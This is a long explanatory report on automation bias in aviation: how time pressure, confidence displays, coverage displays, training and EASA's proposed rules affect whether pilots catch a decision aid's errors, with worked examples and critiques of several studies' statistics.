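People who skip checks under time pressure may follow more wrong advice yet make better decisions on average, because they also reject less good advice. Suppose an unhurried person accepts 85% of an aid's correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones, while a hurried person accepts 95% and 70%. Suppose also that each decision has only two options, so rejecting wrong advice always gives the right answer.

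| Aid's accuracy | Right decisions out of 100, unhurried | Right decisions out of 100, hurried |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82.5 | 88.5 |
| 60% | 75 | 69 |

Hurrying raises acceptance of wrong advice by 30 percentage points in both rows, but it improves overall accuracy in the first and reduces it in the second. With these acceptance rates, hurrying makes no difference to overall accuracy when the aid is right 75% of the time. Hurrying could therefore help a pilot over years of ordinary flights but do harm in the one emergency where the aid is much less accurate.

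In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009) had people search for targets in a simulated drone task with help from an automated aid. Participants with less time depended on the aid more, which improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, gave 129 people two, five or ten seconds to look at two faces and decide whether they showed the same person. After the faces disappeared, participants answered, saw a simulated recognition system's decision and then gave a final answer. They knew the system was right 92.3% of the time.

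The system's advice improved overall accuracy at all three speeds, and most when people had the least time. But when the advice was wrong, it made people less accurate at every speed. On average, people with the advice did worse than the system alone.

The larger benefit under time pressure could arise because people had more errors to correct, so it does not by itself prove that they depended on the system more. If people always accepted half of the right advice that contradicted them, a group that started with 20 wrong answers out of 100 could correct up to 10, while a hurried group that started with 40 could correct up to 20. There were also only two wrong recommendations at each speed, and participants could not look at the faces again after seeing the advice, whereas a pilot can usually recheck the gauges.

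A study of medical specialists had more mixed results. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with estimates from an AI. Each time, they had a time limit for half of the images.

The AI improved performance overall and offset some of the harm from time pressure. But in about 7% of cases, experts who had first answered correctly on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong AI advice. Time pressure did not make these reversals more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts gave the AI's estimate nearly as much weight as their own earlier one, and they relied on it more when time was short.

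A count of wrong decisions would have missed that increase in severity, which could matter a great deal to a pilot. Overestimating the spare runway by 500 metres may be harmful even if a 50-metre error may not be. The 7% is less certain than it looks because some experts might have changed their answers after two weeks even without the AI.

### Rehearsed failures and unexpected ones

Pilots practise emergencies repeatedly, which should leave them more attention for checking. But in training they often know which failure is coming. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015) describes a 2013 study by Casner, Geven and Williams that tested how much this matters. They gave 18 airline pilots three abnormal events from regular training, each in both its familiar form and a less predictable one.

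The pilots responded appropriately and similarly when events followed the training routine. When events came unexpectedly, their responses were less appropriate and varied widely. For example, they had trouble recognising an unexpected wind shear (a sudden change in wind speed or direction). Routine practice had evidently prepared them better to handle a known problem than to recognise one.

Landman and colleagues describe a similar result from their own simulator experiment on aerodynamic stalls, in which the wing loses lift. About 25% fewer pilots followed the recovery procedure when the stall surprised them than when they expected it. This comparison supports the conclusion that surprise was the cause, and not just the difficulty of stalls.

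Recognition is also the step that a diagnostic aid takes over. Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the brittleness problem* that common decision routines for crews still assume that someone can recognise the failure, which is hard when the signs are ambiguous. A correct diagnosis from the aid would solve this problem, but a wrong one could send the crew into a well-rehearsed procedure, and carrying it out smoothly might make them surer that they had identified the right problem. None of these experiments tested that possibility.

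Pilots also differ in how readily they question a first answer. In *Examining flight time, cognitive reflection, workload, stress and metacognition*, Mohan, Simonovic and colleagues (2024) studied 104 airline pilots on two simulated flights from Bogotá, one with a loss of instruments and one with an engine failure. The crews had to decide whether to continue to Miami, divert or return. Examiners gave each pilot one grade for decision-making across both flights.

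The pilots also took a test of *cognitive reflection*, the tendency to resist an obvious but wrong answer. In one question, a bat and ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball seems to cost 10 cents but costs five. Pilots with higher scores tended to get better grades (a correlation of 0.26), as did those with more flying hours (0.25). More hours were linked to better decisions only among pilots who scored low on reflection.

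Reflection explains only a little of the difference in pilots' grades. Adding the reflection score raised the share of variation explained from 23% to 27% in the final statistical model. The paper's abstract puts the share explained by all the predictors at 56%, but that figure seems to come from adding the totals for three successive models (6%, 23% and 27%), even though each total already includes the one before.

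Pilots who felt more rushed received lower grades (a correlation of −0.32), but this link was not significant once the researchers included the other factors. The causation could also run the other way, since a pilot who decides late will feel rushed. Stress was not significantly related to the grades, but the questionnaire measured everyday stress before the session, not stress during the emergencies. This result therefore does not show that pilots decide equally well when frightened. The study also did not test whether reflective pilots are better at catching an aid's errors.

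### When pressure makes people depend on an aid

Stress could make pilots depend more on automation. *Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that stress shifts people from deliberate to intuitive decisions about whether to use an aid. Stress might also lower self-confidence, which would raise dependence under Lee and Moray's rule. Participants in the drone and pathology experiments depended more on automation when time was short, and the US Army aviators were more willing to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high.

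Other evidence suggests that people under pressure are more likely to reject automated advice. In a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey, cited by Rosbach and colleagues, people relied on automation less when time was critical. In Wickens and colleagues' drone study, student pilots under heavy workload were slow to check an aid's alerts if they expected false alarms. Most of the Telluride pilots also stopped using their language-model assistant, though workload was only one possible reason.

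Some studies have found little change under time pressure. In an experiment before their main one, Hua and colleagues used an easier set of faces and found that time pressure had no significant effect on how people used the system. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support* (2009), people matched missiles to missions with a planning aid. They used the automation more often when time was short, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. Using an aid more often does not necessarily mean checking its answers less.

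Differences in effort may explain much of this disagreement. Accepting a recommendation already on the screen takes almost no time and checking it takes longer, so pressure favours acceptance. An assistant that needs a typed question and returns a long answer adds work, so pressure could favour ignoring it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labelled as coming from an AI. They were less likely to correct the wrong ones when doing so took extra effort, which suggests that people can let an error stand even without an emergency.

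The difficulty of the task and the person's own ability matter too. People have little use for an aid if they can answer quickly on their own, which may be why the easier faces produced no significant effect. In the pathology study, experts with more experience, or more confidence in their unaided answers, depended on the AI less, while those who felt more confident when using the AI depended on it more. The last link could reflect false confidence, but experts may also have felt surer when the AI agreed with them, which is often reasonable.

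The effect of pressure may also depend on the aid's record. Pressure could lead a pilot to ignore an aid known for false warnings but to stop checking one that has always worked.

Most of these experiments varied time or workload rather than fear, so they are limited evidence about stress. They support the narrower claim that people often depend more on an aid when time is short, the task is hard and the aid's answer is quick to use. Danger may have a different effect. *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Fahnenstich and colleagues in which higher risk reduced people's trust in AI advice compared with human advice, but changed their behaviour less. A frightened pilot might therefore trust the aid less than usual and still follow it, because there is no time to work out anything better.

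## Displays, training and rules meant to prevent false confidence

A pilot with a damaged aircraft may have only a few minutes to decide, which leaves little time for extra checks. A remedy for false confidence therefore has to direct the pilot to the checks that matter or build the habit of checking long before the emergency. Designers can make an aid describe a problem instead of commanding a response, point out the drawbacks of nearby airports during normal flight, or alert pilots before they ask. But pilots can't tell from these features how far to believe a particular piece of advice.

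### Displaying the aid's confidence

Pilots who know only an aid's overall reliability cannot tell whether a particular piece of advice is more or less reliable than usual. A confidence display rates each piece of advice separately, with a figure or grade.

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that continually updated a decision aid's current confidence. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator with the aid, which used a neural network (a form of machine learning) to help them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw the confidence display.

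The pilots with the updates had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were more likely to reverse their first response when it did not work, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. Reversing quickly matters after a wrong diagnosis because ice on the tail can require nearly the opposite response to ice on the wing. The evidence for this remedy is unusually good because the participants were experienced pilots and the researchers measured stalls as well as agreement with the aid.

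The display also had a drawback. Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, point out that many of the pilots reported always rejecting low-confidence advice, some of which was right. To see how much that could matter, suppose an aid chooses between two responses to ice. It is 90% confident on half of all flights and 60% confident on the other half, and its advice is right at those rates. Without the aid, the pilot would be right 70% of the time on either kind of flight.

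| What the pilot does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Always follows the aid | 75 |
| Follows it at 90%, uses own judgement at 60% | 80 |
| Follows it at 90%, does the opposite at 60% | 65 |

The display helps a pilot who treats low confidence as a reason to reconsider, but harms one who treats it as a sign that the advice is wrong. Its benefit also depends on the pilot's skill. A pilot who would be right only 55% of the time alone makes 72.5 right decisions by using their own judgement when the display shows low confidence, fewer than by always following the aid.

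### An experiment in which confidence information did not help

In their own experiment, Tatasciore and colleagues found no overall benefit from showing people an automated aid's confidence level. They asked 131 students to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 200 missions, weighing travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect the vehicle. The aid recommended one of the two and was right 75% of the time. About half of the students also saw its confidence level, either "somewhat" or "highly" confident.

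The students did use this information. When the aid's confidence was lower, they took longer to decide and rejected more of its advice, both right and wrong. They had become more sceptical but no better at telling good advice from bad.

The two experiments differ in ways that could explain the results. An aircraft responds to the pilot's actions, so pilots who see the aid's confidence falling while the aircraft handles badly have two reasons to change their response. The students made one choice per mission and moved on. They also saw one of two labels instead of a continually updated display, and had far less experience with their task than the instructor pilots had with flying. Confidence information may therefore help people recover from a bad decision more than it helps them avoid one, although neither experiment separated these effects.

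Showing an automated aid's certainty on a finer scale does not necessarily help people use the aid better. Tatasciore and colleagues cite experiments by Bartlett and McCarley in which people judged whether orange or blue dots were more common. An aid displayed its certainty as a rating, as odds such as 39 to 1 or as a percentage. None of these formats improved how people used it.

Results have been better for alarms with an intermediate level, such as "potentially too high" between "ok" and "too high". In the fuel-leak example, 300 of the 1,000 flights on which the pilot suspects a leak have one. An intermediate level lets the designer use the high threshold for a full warning and the low threshold for a "possible leak" message.

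| What the aid displays | Flights with a leak | Flights without a leak | Chance of a leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 249 | 7 | 97% |
| Possible leak | 48 | 105 | 31% |
| Nothing | 3 | 588 | 0.5% |

With an intermediate message, pilots can believe both full warnings and silence, but they must investigate further on 153 flights. The scheme reduces missing warnings for a danger the aid monitors, but pilots might learn to ignore the intermediate message if they usually find nothing wrong.

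### Displaying the risk of a plan

A display can also estimate the risk of what the pilot intends to do, which may be more useful than a confidence rating for the aid's own advice. Parmar and Thomas (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)*, tested a tool that gave the chance that a route would pass within 20 nautical miles (37 km) of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes.

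People tend to underestimate how small risks accumulate. If a route passes five storms and each has an independent 10% chance of coming too close, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. Real storms don't move independently, so a pilot couldn't do this calculation properly even with time to spare.

Novices who had a single figure for the route relied on it and made better decisions in a simplified navigation task. Parmar and Thomas also describe an earlier study in which pilots saw a map of where bad weather was likely but underestimated the risk and flew into those areas. A single figure may be easier to use than a map of probabilities because it gives pilots the information they are looking for. However, the novices had practised with immediate feedback on how accurate the figures were, and few pilots would get such feedback on real diversions.

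### When the displayed confidence is wrong

All of these displays depend on the figure being accurate. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested what happens when the figure is wrong. They asked 126 people to choose which of three cities a photograph showed. Each person answered, saw an AI's suggestion and its percentage confidence, and then gave a final answer. The participants were split into three groups of 42. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, but its average confidence differed between them.

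| Average confidence displayed | How often people adopted the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy from first to final answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 40.5% | 6.5 points |
| 70% (accurate) | 57.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80% (too high) | 69.6% | 7.2 points |

An error of only ten percentage points in the displayed confidence removed about 40% of the AI's benefit in one direction and 45% in the other. Exaggerated confidence led people to accept more wrong advice, and the researchers' measure of misuse rose from 28% to 41%. Understated confidence led them to reject more right advice, and disuse rose from 73% to 83%. These percentages are useful only for comparing the groups, because Li and colleagues must have calculated the rates on different bases. Someone who accepted 28% of wrong advice and rejected 73% of right advice could not have accepted 57% of the advice overall.

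Only 26% of the people who used the overconfident AI recognised it as overconfident, and most thought its confidence was appropriate. The groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the AI, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the effect.

In a second experiment with another 126 people, the researchers told participants during practice whether the AI was overconfident or underconfident, marked each answer immediately and then summarised the AI's performance. About three quarters of participants now recognised that the AI's confidence did not match its accuracy. Participants accepted the overconfident AI's wrong advice less often, but they also rejected its correct advice more often, and their results did not improve significantly.

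People who were told that the AI's confidence scores were too high apparently concluded that it was also less accurate. Their trust in its predictions averaged 4.4, compared with 5.2 among people in the first experiment who had not been told, although the AI was right equally often in both experiments. It would have been more sensible to subtract ten points from each confidence score and keep using the advice. Pilots who hear that a planner's confidence scores are too high might likewise stop using it, even though it is still better than guessing.

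None of the participants in these experiments were pilots, and getting a city wrong had no consequences. But their task was easier than a cockpit emergency in one important respect, because the researchers told them exactly what was wrong with the score. An airline could not do that for a fault it had not discovered. Given these results, it is risky to add a confidence figure to a cockpit aid without first testing the figure in the emergencies where pilots will use it.

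### Dangers outside the model

Even an accurate score can give a pilot false confidence about a danger the aid does not model, because the aid calculates the score only from the data it has.

Suppose a diversion planner displays a 95% chance of success on 1,000 flights, and the diversion goes as planned on 950 of them, so the score is perfectly calibrated. On 10 of the flights, a large airport nearby has closed and the recommended airport has filled up with other aircraft, so the diversion fails every time. The planner has no traffic data, so it displays 95% there too. A pilot who trusts the score will be slightly underconfident on the other 990 flights, where the success rate is 96%, and overconfident by 95 percentage points on the 10 affected by the closure.

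Calibrating the score on real outcomes therefore accounts for the missing factor on average but cannot show which flights have it. Data from more flights would make the average more precise but still would not identify those flights.

Engineers can also program an aid to lower its score when its readings differ from those it was designed or trained to handle. This might lower the score for an unusual combination of nine failed systems, but it would not do so for a crowded airport when the runway, weather and fuel readings all look normal.

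McGuirl and Sarter's display could reduce errors because the aid's confidence varied with the conditions it was assessing. A confidence display mainly helps with wrong estimates. It can also help with missing warnings when a sensor reading falls just short of the threshold, but not when the aid was never built to consider the danger.

### Showing what the aid has not checked

A coverage display would list the factors behind a recommendation and any relevant ones the aid had left out. For example, it might show "traffic: not checked" beside Hanover. It could also give the age of the data, such as "runway notices: 40 minutes old", because outdated data may be as dangerous as missing data.

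A display that lists what the system does not monitor helps pilots interpret the absence of a warning. A pilot who reads "fuel leaks: not monitored" knows that there could be a leak even without a warning, and can check the fuel.

Tatasciore and colleagues tested something close to this. For half of the missions, their display showed which environmental factors the aid had considered and how it expected each to affect the two plans. With this display, students used the advice more accurately, decided faster and reported a lower workload. But the display also explained the aid's calculations, so the experiment cannot show how much the list of factors contributed. The students would also have had to work out for themselves which factors the list left out.

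A list of omissions may affect pilots differently from an explanation, because an entry reading "not checked" gives them a reason to look elsewhere, while an explanation mostly gives them reasons to accept the recommendation. In earlier experiments by the same group, explanations improved people's acceptance of right advice more than their rejection of wrong advice. Tatasciore and colleagues cite another study in which more transparency made people worse at telling right advice from wrong. NASA's pilots may also have moved towards an incomplete ranking when they saw the planner's reasons.

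A list of every factor the planner leaves out could be too long to use. If it names 20 factors and one of them matters in the emergency, a pilot who has time to check two at random has a 10% chance of finding it. If the display names only the four most relevant factors, including the one that matters, the chance rises to 50%.

An automated planner needs less data to warn about a specific missing factor than to account for it. A planner with no traffic data could still follow a rule to mark traffic at nearby airports as unchecked when a large airport closes. The designer has to know that traffic matters but doesn't need to supply the figures.

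A list of conditions that an automated aid has not accounted for would omit any that nobody anticipated. If the list looked complete, pilots could take it as proof that the aid had covered everything else. The problem is worse for a language-model assistant, which has no fixed set of conditions to report. Its developers could at least display which manuals it searched and which live data it received.

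The pilots in the Hamburg scenario already knew that their planner did not account for anything outside its table, but many still forgot about traffic. A coverage display would put a specific reminder beside the advice when the pilot needed it. This should work better than a general warning, but pilots might soon stop noticing a message that appears beside every recommendation.

### Teaching people about automation bias

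A training experiment in Skitka's NASA report shows that some reminders can have little effect. Of 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. They did the same simulated flight task as in the earlier monitoring study, with six unannounced events, six wrong instructions and the same general caution about the aid's errors.

Skitka divided the participants into three training groups. In addition, half of the participants saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid.

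| What the training told students | Average number of wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid's instructions | 3.84 |
| They must check every instruction | 3.31 |
| People depend too much on aids, which leads to omission and commission errors, and they must check every instruction | 2.59 |

Learning about the errors reduced commission errors (following wrong instructions) by about a third compared with normal training. Students with the best training still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, even though an accurate gauge or map was on the same screen. The "Verify" prompt had no significant effect.

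The statistical evidence for the training effect is weaker than Skitka reports. Skitka gives F = 12.80, and a value at least that large would have a probability of about 0.00002 if training made no difference. But the averages and standard deviations imply an F of about 3.8, with a probability of about 0.03. The printed figure is close to a number from an intermediate step in the calculation, so it may be a copying error.

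The recalculated result still supports teaching people about the errors over normal training, but not clearly over simply ordering them to check everything. Skitka reports a significant difference between the group taught about the errors and the group ordered to check, but they differed by only 0.72 errors, and by the same recalculation the difference would have to be about 1.1 to be significant.

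The report also doesn't show whether the training made students reject more of the aid's correct instructions, because Skitka gives results only for the 12 events in which the aid failed. An airline would need to know this before adopting the training, because a course that prevented one commission error but caused two rejections of good advice might leave crews less safe.

### Why nothing reduced omission errors

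Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, and neither training, the prompt nor a second person changed this significantly. (Skitka also writes that only 51% of participants made any omission errors, but this is impossible given the average and the standard deviation of 1.81, so the true share was probably higher.)

The "Verify" prompt could not have helped directly when the aid was silent, because it appeared only with an instruction. The training told students to watch the gauges even during silence. But silence, unlike a wrong instruction, gave them no specific claim to check and no cue for when to check. A student could intend to keep watching the gauges and still look away during the ten seconds when one was in the red.

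If this explanation is right, a more promising habit would be to check at fixed times or points in a flight, whether or not the aid has displayed anything. For instance, pilots could compare fuel against the plan every ten minutes. Skitka did not test this, and frequent checks would take time from other work in an emergency.

The lack of benefit from a second person is more surprising. If each of two people missed 31% of the events and their lapses were independent, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time, so pairs would have missed about 0.6 events out of six. With 48 pairs and 48 individuals, the experiment would probably have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have missed a difference of half an event.

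One explanation, suggested by Skitka's review of earlier research, is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when sharing responsibility for a task. In one study of spotting brief flashes on a screen, groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone. A person who expects a colleague to notice problems may watch less carefully, much as a person with an automated aid does.

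But the second students in Skitka's experiment divided their time between monitoring and solving 75 multiplication problems, which were meant to represent a co-pilot's other work. Only the student in the pilot's role could respond to events. A crew that explicitly assigned one person to watch the gauges might do better.

Working pilots might also do better than students, since airlines train them to cross-check each other. NASA ran a parallel simulator study with professional pilots in two-person crews, and Skitka reports that automation bias remained a problem. Because no pilots in that study flew alone, it shows that a second pilot does not eliminate these errors, but it does not show whether a second pilot reduces them. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick based their conclusion that teams did no better than individuals on the student data.

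### Preparing pilots to question AI

Newer training proposals go beyond warning pilots about automation bias. Ziakkas, Sarikaya and Henneberry (2026), in *Training Challenges in Human*, recommend simulator exercises in which an AI behaves ambiguously and there is no clearly right answer. Pilots would practise saying aloud that they are unsure, describing how the AI's output differs from what they expected, and following a set method for confirming or challenging it. Instructors would assess both how well the pilots did this and whether the flight ended safely.

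A first officer who says "I expected it to choose Berlin" gives the captain a reason to check the AI's choice again. Training pilots to speak up like this suits wrong estimates better than missing warnings, because a missing warning gives them no output to challenge. Ziakkas and colleagues base their proposals on a qualitative analysis and did not test them. They also note that regulators have no common framework for the skills pilots need to work with AI, which makes it hard for airlines to design or assess this training.

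Shively, Lachter and colleagues at NASA and San Jose State University propose extending crew resource management training to cover automated teammates. Airlines developed this training about 40 years earlier, after investigators blamed accidents on crews, to get pilots to draw on each other's knowledge. Extending it could encourage pilots to treat an aid's advice as an opinion they can question.

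Training that treats an automated aid as part of a team could encourage pilots to give its advice more weight than it deserves, as the students in Wiczorek and Meyer's experiment seemed to do. A pilot can ask a human colleague whether they have considered traffic and get an honest "no". The training would need to make clear which automated aids can answer such a question.

To address missing warnings more directly, an airline could disable one alert during a simulator session without telling the crew, then show them afterwards what they had missed. But it is uncertain whether one memorable session would still affect how a pilot checks for problems after a year of flights on which every alert worked.

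### What EASA proposes to require

Rules can make manufacturers deal with these problems before an aid reaches a cockpit. EASA began developing such rules for AI before the current proposals. According to its *Artificial Intelligence Roadmap 2.0* (2023), it had already applied its guidance to individual certification projects through special conditions.

On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first regulatory proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, in response to the European Union's AI Act. EASA expects the proposal to maintain the current level of safety while making it easier to introduce AI in other parts of aviation later. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* describes it as the first comprehensive attempt at a regulatory framework for AI across all aviation sectors. Ryan reports that public comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA's responses were still pending in September. A second proposal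 will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

EASA (2026) sorts AI into levels by the role it leaves to people. Level 1 systems assist a person, so a planner that only recommends an airport would probably belong there. Level 2 systems make decisions or act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention. Guidance on Level 3 is newer. In June 2026, EASA released a draft covering operations in which the responsible person may be elsewhere or not present at all.

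EASA wants the person overseeing the system to have a clear and workable role, with suitable training, alerts, and ways to override the system and recover from its failures. It adds that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough". It also wants users to have the information they need to understand the system's purpose, limitations, assumptions and outputs, in as much detail as the situation requires.

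Manufacturers could meet a requirement to disclose limitations with something like a coverage display or with a paragraph in a manual. The paragraph might help pilots no more than the general warning did in the Hamburg scenario. EASA's approach would be more effective if manufacturers had to show that pilots act on the information during a realistic emergency.

The conference paper includes questions that regulators could use for this purpose, such as what a system should not be used for, whether tests cover abnormal conditions and rare cases, and whether the expected human role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. A manufacturer that relies on the pilot to catch errors should find the last question hard to answer without an experiment in which the aid gives wrong advice. EASA offers these questions as a basis for early discussions, not as requirements.

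EASA also wants the amount of evidence to reflect the risk and how much people depend on the system. For AI tools used by approved aviation organisations, it suggests that formal qualification may be unnecessary if someone fully and independently verifies the output. That is reasonable when an engineer has a week to repeat a calculation, but it would be a poor basis for approving a cockpit aid, because pilots do not always check advice even when they can. The pilots who saw the fire message had other indicators available, and almost all of them shut the engine down.

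Rules that keep a useful aid out of the cockpit can also make flying less safe. EASA notes that some AI applications can reduce existing risks or allow safety improvements that conventional methods could not achieve. If a requirement makes certification too expensive, crews could be left to work out landing distances by hand and make errors of their own.

### The pilots' associations

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint paper by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), calls for AI to give pilots options and never a fixed outcome. Pilots should be able to see how the system selected the options and how confident it is in each. They should choose which option to use, if any, decide when to carry it out, and be able to override any automation that an AI controls.

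The associations want pilots' trust in AI to match how reliable it is. They object to regulators promoting trust for its own sake, and argue that trust should come from certification, training and an accurate understanding of the system. They also warn that an AI may stop responding or make up an answer at the limits of the conditions it was designed for, without making clear to the pilot that it has reached them.

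ECA and IFALPA also argue that if a pilot and an AI share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable for the result. They worry that people would then protect themselves from blame instead of aiming for the best outcome. The pilot's remark about using a planner's screenshot in court suggests that this worry is realistic.

Both associations represent pilots and have an interest in preserving pilots' authority, but the experiments with command displays and with the Hanover recommendation support parts of their argument.

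Offering several options only partly prevents false confidence. If a planner has no traffic data, all three airports it offers may be full. A ranked list also makes the top option feel like a recommendation, and comparing three airports takes time that the crew may not have. The confidence levels that the associations requested could also mislead crews. Li and colleagues found that inaccurate levels changed people's decisions without most of them noticing.

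### The case for more automated authority

The opposing argument is that people sometimes make a good system worse, as they did in the face-matching and product-judging experiments. In such cases, a rule that gives the human the final decision protects against the machine's errors but allows more human errors.

Suppose pilots reject 10% of an aid's correct advice and 40% of its wrong advice, and that rejecting wrong advice always leads to the right decision. If the aid is right 95% of the time, the pilots make 87.5 right decisions out of 100, compared with 95 if the aid decided alone. If it is right only 60% of the time, they make 70, compared with 60. The two approaches do equally well when the aid is right 80% of the time. The case for letting the aid decide alone therefore depends on how accurate it is in the emergency itself, which may not be clear from its record on ordinary flights.

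Time can matter as much as accuracy. A pilot about to hit the ground has no time to compare options, so the F-16's collision system takes control instead of giving advice. An incapacitated pilot cannot choose an airport. Automation that takes over in these situations has a narrow purpose and a clear condition for acting. Choosing an airport after an unusual failure involves many more factors, and the software may lack information about some of them. The crew also often has several minutes to think.

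Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, compare the design philosophies of Airbus and Boeing and find that each has its own risks. Airbus has traditionally given software more power to keep the aircraft within safe limits, while Boeing has left more final authority with the pilot. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the comparison, concludes in a summary that organisations can reduce automation bias, but that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, especially when people are under stress.

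A faulty landing distance on a screen causes harm only if a pilot acts on it, but software with more authority can act on an error itself. On Lion Air flight 610, MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading by itself and pushed the nose down. The override that ECA and IFALPA demand is meant for such cases, but it helps only if the pilots recognise that the automation is wrong and have enough time and height left to use it.
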